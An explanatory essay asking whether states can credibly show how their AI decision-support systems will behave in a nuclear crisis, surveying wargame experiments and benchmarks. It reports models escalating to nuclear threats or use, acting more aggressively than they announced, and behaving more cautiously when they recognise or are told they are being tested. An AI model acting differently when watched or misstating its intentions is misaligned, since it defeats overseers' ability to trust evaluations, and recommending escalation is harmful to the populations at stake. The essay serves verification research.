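# Can states credibly demonstrate how their AI decision-support systems will behave in a crisis?

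## What would a state have to prove to its rival?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human who decides. Armed forces have long used simple versions, for instance to estimate how many civilians an air strike would harm. Newer systems contribute more to the decision. They use large AI models, the general-purpose kind behind commercial chatbots, to read intelligence, interpret what an opponent is doing and rank possible responses. If two nuclear-armed states both rely on such advice, each would benefit from knowing what the other's system will recommend in a crisis, but neither can easily find out. To reassure its rival, a state would have to show that its system will not push towards escalation, meaning a more intense or wider conflict, up to nuclear use.

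### Systems in use and in development

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions of decision-support software in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what will happen next, such as where enemy troops will move, or recommend what to do. One product may do all three in a single session, as in an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask for targets, and the system merges intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system reworks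 the options using only nearby forces and reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius. Officers then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

The Maven Smart System, made by the US data company Palantir, is already widely used. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Maven incorporates Claude, a commercial model from the US company Anthropic.

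A newer American project, Agent Network, goes further towards giving advice. It came out of a strategy memorandum in which the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered work on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for everything from campaign planning to the strike itself. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department says Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets.

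China is seeking similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to forecast political tensions from news and social media, and at least one was for support to commanders planning a response to major international events. The requests show what the Chinese military wants, which may differ from what it has fielded. They also suggest that Chinese planners see decision support as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in their officer corps. Officers with those weaknesses may be the least able to overrule the software.

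By their makers' descriptions, none of these systems is an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it can kill people at once, while the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate only while forces carry out a mission, whereas decision support also shapes the earlier choice of targets and means. They warn, though, that the distinction can blur in practice when the human passively approves whatever the software proposes. US policy still treats the two very differently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support systems.

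Most public examples concern targeting, which is far below the level of deciding to start or widen a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to influence that decision too, either through automated self-defence, where a machine's response starts the fighting, or through decision-support systems that leave the final decision to humans. AI could affect nuclear decisions even if no government puts it into its nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in neighbouring intelligence and planning systems will influence what leaders believe is happening, and that they may not know it.

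### A radar warning

Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, Arden and Belmark, are in the third week of a standoff over a strait. Before dawn an Arden radar picks up four fast objects rising from Belmark's coast. They may be missiles, or the radar may be faulty. If they are missiles, the first will land in eleven minutes. Arden's decision-support system combines the radar track with satellite images, radio intercepts and a month of Belmark's manoeuvres, and puts three ranked options in front of the commander on duty:

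1. Strike the base from which the objects rose.
2. Disperse Arden's mobile missile launchers and raise the alert level.
3. Hold fire, check the radar against a second sensor and call Belmark on the hotline.

Belmark knows that the objects are weather rockets and can guess that Arden has seen them. But it cannot see the list, and it most needs to know the order. If Belmark's leaders believe that Arden's software puts the strike at the top, and that tired officers tend to take the top item, they have a reason to move their launchers out of reach or fire them before losing them. If they move the launchers, Arden's satellites will detect it, and the software will treat the movement as further evidence of an attack.

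Suppose that being struck first would do Belmark 100 units of harm, that striking first would do it 70, because Arden would retaliate with what survived, and that a crisis that passes without an attack would do none. If Belmark waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that Arden attacks, so striking first becomes the smaller loss once Belmark puts that probability above 70 per cent. The numbers are invented and real leaders do not reason so neatly, but the example shows why Belmark's beliefs about the software matter even when the software is cautious. Shanahan makes the same point about nuclear command, where the mere perception that a state is bringing in AI could be destabilising.

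There is some evidence that experienced people worry less than this. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the organisers split the players at random into two groups, which played the same game except that only one received an estimate of the rival's AI capability. The two groups chose much the same mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, with no statistically significant difference. But players in the uninformed group reached out to the rival more, and said that a mutual understanding of each side's AI would make the situation more stable. With so few players, the games could have missed a moderate effect, and they predate the present generation of AI systems. The results are evidence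 against the idea that ignorance of a rival's AI by itself drives leaders to rash choices, and they suggest that leaders would welcome reassurance if someone could supply it.

### Four things that must all be true

The statement "Our system will not push us towards escalation" contains four claims, and Belmark has reason for confidence only if all four are true.

Arden's system must recommend restraint across the situations that matter. Restraint has to mean something like advising against force while the evidence is ambiguous and slower options remain. It cannot mean always backing down, since a state whose software was known to advise surrender would invite attack, and Arden would never field it. The range of situations is the harder problem. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* explains that adversaries deliberately act unexpectedly,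 so training data can stop being representative soon after a conflict begins, and the outputs may become unreliable. Good behaviour in familiar scenarios therefore does not show how the system would behave in unfamiliar ones, and a real crisis between nuclear powers will be unfamiliar.

Arden must also prove that it uses the same system that Belmark examines. Unlike a missile on a launcher, software can be copied perfectly and looks the same from outside whatever it contains, so Arden could show visitors a cautious model and run another in the command post. Even the same model may give different advice there, because its instructions, data feeds and connected programs all affect what it recommends.

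After the examination, the system must stay the same, or Belmark must learn of any changes. But current policy encourages frequent changes. The Department of War's memorandum calls for the latest commercial models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in buying them. It also calls for designs that let the department replace components at commercial speed. Many of the Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues read set acquisition timelines of three to six months. An examination that took half a year could describe a system that no longer existed. Freezing the system would not solve the problem, because the ICRC's point about changing conditions means that a model may need retraining during a war to remain fit for use. Belmark would then have to examine the system again each time Arden retrained it.

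Last, Arden must show that its people use the advice as it says they do. Inspecting the software will not reveal this, because it depends on officers, procedures and fatigue. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question. It says this bias is stronger under pressure and can leave the human simply approving what the machine recommends. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that even alert officers face a choice the system has already framed. An officer in Arden's command post who rejects the first option will probably take the second, and may never think of one the system didn't offer.

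People who judge independently can also catch a bad system's errors. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. To predict how Arden will behave, a rival would have to know whether Arden's officers have the time and authority to reject a warning as Petrov did.

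The claim is true only if all four parts are true, so moderate doubt about each part adds up to serious doubt about the whole. If Belmark were 90 per cent sure of each part, and the parts were independent, it could be only about 66 per cent sure of the claim.

### What would count as proof, and for whom

Evidence is credible if a state with a more dangerous system could not produce it, or could do so only at great sacrifice. A clean test record is therefore stronger evidence the harder the tests are for a dangerous system to pass. Suppose Belmark thinks Arden's system is equally likely to be cautious or dangerous, and Arden publishes a clean record. A cautious system would certainly pass. If a dangerous one would pass nine times in ten, Belmark's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous should fall only from 50 per cent to about 47. If a dangerous one would pass one time in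 twenty, the estimate should fall to about 5 per cent.

Verification means checking a state's claim without having to trust that state. It is more demanding than a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which include hotlines and advance notice of exercises, are usually voluntary and reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A notice that weather rockets would fly that morning might have prevented the crisis in the strait, but neither Arden nor Belmark would have learned anything from it about the other's software.

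How much proof a state must offer depends on its audience. Assuring itself is easiest, though still difficult. Arden's own engineers have access to the model, the logs and the officers, and nobody gains from fooling them, so they face only the technical problem of finding out what the system does. The testing and oversight that the Department of War promises for Agent Network are this kind of assurance. An ally doesn't start with that access and may fear that the system will drag it into a war, but it shares enough of Arden's interests that Arden may give it access to secrets and expect it to guard them.

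Rivals both have motives to misuse the exchange. *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes reassuring an adversary as showing it that it need not attack out of insecurity. But a state that plans an attack also wants its victim to feel secure, and would offer the same evidence. Belmark must therefore ask whether a deceitful Arden would also have supplied every document and demonstration it receives, and Arden must ask whether Belmark will use what it learns to predict or trick the system. The commentary proposes that leaders use AI-driven simulations to make their intentions clear. That may help between friends, but a rival would be looking at a simulation built by the state it suspects, and a dangerous state could produce one as easily as a peaceful state could.

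### The case that no method exists

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, doubt that anyone can meet this standard at present. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they write that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They conclude that if states deployed such models in military roles today, no one could realistically enforce an arms control agreement covering them.

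Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification was possible because inspectors could take physical measurements of missiles, and trained experts on either side could check the results against objective standards. Nothing comparable exists for a model's future decisions. Interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal activity how it reaches its outputs, is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. Behaviour is no more reliable as evidence, because a model may comply outwardly while its internal reasoning differs. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that appears to follow protocol perfectly and advocate restraint, but discounts an ally's confirmation and finally recommends a pre-emptive strike. They also note that decades of negotiation have produced no formal verification regime for the treaty banning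 biological weapons. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes fast and has both civilian and military uses.

Fujimoto and Benz's position paper does not give enough evidence to fully support its conclusion. In the experiments it cites, language models escalated simulated crises while acting as national leaders, whereas a decision-support system advises a person who may reject its advice. The paper's imagined command system shows what could go wrong, but not how often it would. Fujimoto and Benz also do not treat the gap as permanent. They want AI researchers to build the missing tools with arms control experts, and suggest that states proceed cautiously in the meantime.

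The claim also concerns the hardest thing a state could try to prove, which is how a model will decide in circumstances nobody has yet seen. Refuting it would require a method that covers all four parts of Arden's assurance and works even when Arden wants to cheat. If a method settled only one part, such as whether the examined system is the one in use, Fujimoto and Benz would still be right about escalation, but Belmark would have something it could check.

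## How do AI models behave in simulated crises?

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises since at least 2024, and their results are the closest public evidence of what software like Arden's might advise. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models each play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated, in patterns the researchers found hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another early experiment, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models separately simulated the same teams. According to Payne's (2026) summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly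 affected the models' choices. The models in both experiments are now several generations old.

### Deadlines and reputations

Payne, of King's College London, tested how models handle a longer contest in which each side builds a reputation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, publicly announced an intended action and separately chose its real action, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, a random accident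 made a move more escalatory than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

Deadlines reversed the results. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models, while Claude won all six of its own. In games with a fixed final turn, GPT-5.2 won six of eight and Claude won only two of six. The change came from GPT-5.2's greater willingness to escalate. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack). It seldom used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but used them in every game with a deadline. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. According to its notes, it saw GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

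A losing side that holds back on the last turn is certain to lose, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning gave this as a reason to escalate. The radar warning in the strait also sets a deadline of eleven minutes. If Belmark had studied GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games, it would have wrongly expected restraint. Payne concludes that anyone testing a model for safety must vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different plots, which may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint under deadlines. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, but both times an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

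The gap between signals and actions also matters for Belmark's problem, because a rival's past conduct is often the best evidence available. At low levels of escalation, Claude's moves matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, where nuclear use begins, they matched only 27 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of cases Claude acted more aggressively than it had announced. At the highest levels it exceeded its signal 60 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. A long run of kept promises in minor disputes would therefore have been weak evidence of how Claude would act in a major one, because even a dangerous system can easily behave well when little is at stake.

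Trusting each other's signals did not make the games safer either. When Claude played itself, each copy rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached the nuclear rungs by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne calls this a credibility trap, in which each side believed the other's threats and hurried to outdo them. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were just as credible, but the game ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The contrast is only suggestive, because each pairing played one game. It may arise because credibility makes an opponent's behaviour easier to predict, and whether that calms a crisis depends on the behaviour. In open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they escalated because of it. Opponents might respond the same way to a state that proved its software was cautious, which gives Arden a reason to demonstrate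 less than it could.

The rules of Payne's games encouraged escalation, so the finding that 95 per cent of them saw tactical nuclear use is easy to misread. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that such experiments have produced. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and enough territory won the game. A real leader would not count a nuclear exchange as a gain because it moved a border. The rules explain less well why no model, in any of the 21 games, chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. All three companies have since released newer models, so the tournament is better evidence of how much a deadline can matter than of what any current model would do.

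### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) can test whether a model repeats its choice when it faces the same decision again. A game that unfolds over many turns can't show this, because it never presents exactly the same decision twice. The team came from CSIS, which ran the crisis games with experienced officials, and from Scale AI, a US company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the purpose is to learn how models respond before anyone uses them to inform real decisions. Belmark would also like to know how Arden's system responds before it informs real decisions.

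Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by naming different real countries as the state that must decide and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

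The models differed most on escalation. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both models have Chinese developers, so nationality does not explain the gap. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

A model's behaviour in one area was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models answered no at least 99 per cent of the time when asked whether to build nuclear weapons. If Arden published its system's answers on proliferation, they would look excellent but barely distinguish it from any other model.

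Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and the rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Language models generate text partly at random, which explains some of this variation. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options on each run, which may have contributed, although no position attracted much more than an equal share of the answers.

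Variation between runs makes a dangerous recommendation easy to miss. Suppose Arden's system would recommend a nuclear threat in one out of ten runs of a particular scenario. If Belmark watched five runs, it would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no such recommendation. If the rate were one in a hundred, Belmark would need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the recommendation at least once. Running one scenario 299 times is easy, but doing so for every scenario, country and wording that might matter requires far more access than a demonstration normally involves.

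A more consistent model would be easier to test but not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. Belmark could at least plan around a system that reliably gave the same harsh advice in the same situation, but even Arden would not know in advance what advice a system like DeepSeek would give in a crisis.

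Single questions also leave out what happens as a conflict goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the early game with invented countries to study how models choose targets. Three models each played 30 simulations of a 14-turn air war, with options that included strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one purely civilian target in about 17 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in about two thirds. Drinkall also assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to every strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a port or a power station. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Each estimate is rough because it is based on only three historical attacks, but the method was the same throughout. A test that stopped after the first few turns would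 have made all three models look more careful than they were over the whole war.

### Country, wording and language

In the nuclear benchmark, the country that a model advised affected its recommendations more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the recommendations when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, although nothing else in the scenario changed. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias. Some states' doctrines threaten early nuclear use, and in a sample of answers that the team read, a quarter of those written for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A system should take account of the doctrine of the state it serves. But Arden could not reassure Belmark with tests set in invented countries, because the names alone might change the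 recommendation.

The added sentences had smaller effects. One version of each escalation prompt described the situation as a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike affected only DeepSeek, by 5.4 points. These shifts are modest given that the sentences practically suggest the answer, which is evidence against the idea that any change of wording can make a model recommend anything.

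Language had much larger effects on some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models from six providers advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a ten-round contest over a resource. The first nine rounds were fixed, in three versions that left Alpha losing, level or winning. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy its opponent and win the contest at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often five of the models recommended a launch, as a percentage of runs, first in English and then in Japanese.

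| Model (results from Touchent) | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Like GPT-5.2, the other four models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so Japanese reduced launches only in models that did not always recommend one in English. Other languages did not consistently reduce launches either. French raised Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate from 53 to 100 per cent when Alpha was already winning.

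Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the history in which Alpha was winning. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in English, the model recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it recommended a launch in 37 per cent. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 per cent for English reasoning and 7 per cent for Japanese reasoning, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims and that the models learned this focus in training. The Japanese answers did mention moral costs more often, even though the prompt contained no moral vocabulary, but the experiment could not test the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6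 produced the translations, which may have introduced small differences. These cannot explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent, because the English prompt stayed the same.

The English-only figures may be the most troubling for a demonstration. Without any instruction about reasoning, Sonnet recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs. Adding a sentence that told it to write out its analysis in English, the language it would presumably have used anyway, more than doubled that rate. An Arden engineer might add such a sentence, perhaps so that officers could follow the analysis, without suspecting that it would affect the advice.

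GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across the three 2026 experiments. In Touchent's game it recommended a nuclear launch in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition. In the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios. In Payne's tournament it was the most restrained player until a deadline approached, and then became one of the most dangerous. The tasks differed, and a launch that brings certain victory without retaliation is a much easier choice than one that invites a counterstrike. Still, a rival that had read only one of the three studies would have formed a confident but mistaken view of how GPT-5.2 behaves in general.

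Models show some consistent patterns in simulated crises. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100, in 640 versions of five scenarios with 100 runs of each. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of quick victory raised it by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by considerably less. Most of the four other models tested responded similarly to the same two factors, even though average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The exception was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was less willing to invade when the chance of victory was better. A rival might therefore find it easier to learn which facts make a system more willing to use force than to learn how large their effect is. Even these patterns can shift. *Language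 models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that a single sentence announcing a test made 20 newer models less willing to start a war.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested two simple ways to reduce escalation in the early game with eight countries. The study used Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to train it away from harmful outputs, and ran each version of the game ten times. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent and made the games more alike. Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, cut the score by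 57 per cent, and nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt instead cut the score by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users without technical training can control the problem at no cost. Their evidence comes from one small model in one game, which is weak support for such a general claim, but other evidence points the same way. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives during an Arctic crisis. ChatGPT used armed coastguard ships, an export ban and staged media footage, but never made a direct nuclear threat in five turns. Russia specialists found it more measured than the Kremlin tends to be. Wolfe attributes this caution partly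 to the prompt, which included a scoring rule that penalised escalation.

These results should be more welcome to Arden's engineers than to Belmark, because they suggest that the engineers can make a system more cautious without retraining it. If 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, Arden could undo the reduction by deleting them after the demonstration, or an officer could replace them during a crisis with an instruction to present bolder options. To reassure Belmark, Arden would have to show which instructions and settings the command post uses, as well as which model. Low temperature offers limited help. It makes a model more likely to give the same answer to the same prompt, but in a crisis every new radar track and intelligence report changes the prompt.

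### What commercial models can tell a rival

None of these experiments tested a fielded military system. Payne's models played national leaders rather than advisers. Touchent told the model that its leadership expected it to win, set no penalty for destroying a country, and presented the exercise as an academic game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A military system would work from classified data, with its own instructions and perhaps additional training. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested and needs a separate evaluation. The cause of the escalation is also unknown, according to League and Dawson (2026), who had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* If the rules of the games cause it, a system used outside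 a game may not have the same tendency to escalate.

Human advisers may be no more consistent. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their scenarios, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether agreement on 43 per cent of prompts is worse than officers would achieve if they answered the same question five times with no memory of their earlier answers.

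Armed forces build on the same commercial models, as Maven reportedly does with Claude, which partly answers these doubts. Drinkall lists American military contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and argues that developers find it hard to remove ingrained tendencies from a trained model, so some of the risks could plausibly survive retraining for military use. The benchmark is also closer to real decision support than the tournament is, because models recommend an option from a list, much as staff officers prepare several courses of action for a commander.

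It is better to accept that percentages such as the 93 per cent launch rate in a board game do not predict behaviour in a command post. But the objection assumes that different instructions, data and roles would change how a model behaves, and the experiments support that assumption. This makes Belmark's task difficult, because results from a public model would not describe Arden's system, and results from Arden's system in one configuration might not describe it in another. Fixed instructions and specialised training could make a fielded system much steadier than a general chatbot, and the wide gap between Gemini and DeepSeek shows that developers can measure and compare steadiness. Arden could run those measurements on its own system, but Belmark would need a reason to believe the results.

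Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view in *Position*, arguing that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In Matlin's view, games can expose failures, but good performance in a game is not a safety case. A single reckless recommendation would prove that Arden's system can give reckless advice, but Belmark could not infer from a hundred cautious ones what the system would recommend in the eleven minutes after a radar warning if nobody had tested it against a deadline.

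## Do test results predict what a system will recommend in a real crisis?

Suppose Arden tries to settle Belmark's doubts by running its system through thousands of simulated crises, many of them with deadlines, and the system never recommends a strike. Belmark can work out how much to conclude from this with a short calculation, but the calculation rests on an assumption that is likely to fail in a real crisis.

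### What a clean record proves

If a system recommends a strike with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no strike recommendation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs with no strike recommendation, Belmark can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Arden needs about 30,000 such runs to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

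Whether 0.1 per cent is reassuring depends on how often officers consult the system. At that rate, officers who queried it 500 times during a standoff would have a 39 per cent chance of receiving at least one recommendation to strike. Arden could lower the bound by running more tests. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the nuclear benchmark alone included far more than 30,000 responses.

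Repeating a scenario shows how much the advice varies within it, but only adding different scenarios helps find the situations that trigger a strike recommendation. Suppose Arden reaches 3,000 runs by using 30 scenarios 100 times each, and its system always recommends a strike in one kind of situation, which makes up 2 per cent of those the scenario writers might have chosen. There is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 30 scenarios is of that kind, in which case all 3,000 runs will be clean. Clean results from 30 scenarios give an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the share of situations that trigger a strike recommendation, however many times each scenario is repeated.

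Even 3,000 different scenarios bound the rate only for situations that come from the same source. A pollster can generalise from a sample of voters because the sample comes from the electorate. Crises between nuclear powers are rare and unlike one another, so Arden has no comparable population to sample and must rely on what its scenario writers can imagine. If false alarms like the one in the strait make up one in a thousand of their scenarios, there is a 5 per cent chance that 3,000 runs include none. A system that recommends a strike at every such alarm could therefore still satisfy the bound of 0.1 per cent. If the writers never thought of that kind of alarm, adding more runs would not test how the system responds to it.

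Belmark should still learn something from a long clean record, since a system that stays calm in thousands of varied scenarios probably has some general tendency towards restraint. But the 3/n formula can't show how far that tendency extends, so Belmark has to judge that for itself. That judgement can be badly wrong, as GPT-5.2's reversal under a deadline shows.

### When the model recognises the test

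A model may also notice that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions and asked them to tell which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. The sessions were chats and coding work, not military planning. The study also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think of it unprompted or act on it.

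Chupilkin's 2026 experiment measured how much announcing a test changes AI models' judgements about war. Twenty models from 13 developers played a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Each scenario listed five forecasts: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each forecast was either low or high, which gives 32 combinations. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times per combination. They then did the same with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The experiment produced 12,800 ratings.

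The sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). Willingness fell in all 20 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed least, by 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. A rival who saw only the ratings given with the sentence would have thought every model more peaceful than it was without it.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, Chupilkin found no clear change in the average weight on civilian victims, but the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, which favour war, and to military losses and economic cost. An auditor who inferred the system's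 priorities from an announced test would therefore also get them wrong.

This is strong evidence that framing matters but weaker evidence about evaluation awareness. The added sentence mentions human values, so it may work partly as an instruction to be humane. Chupilkin notes that the design cannot separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values", and that the results do not show deception by any model. An inspection by a rival would rarely contain such an obvious cue, but it might contain many weaker ones, such as tidy scenarios, invented place names and a long series of crises with no consequences.

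Models also adjust their behaviour to tests without an announcement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's own report about Claude Mythos 5.2. The company reviewed records of its safety audits with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the records, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

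Awareness of being tested can shift a model's behavior in either direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models frame their suspicion of a test in different ways, with different effects on their behavior, so simply suppressing the suspicion is an unreliable fix. The academic framing in Touchent's game, for instance, made some models more likely to consider a launch. Belmark therefore could not correct for awareness by adding 13 points to the score of Arden's system.

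### When the model takes reality for a test

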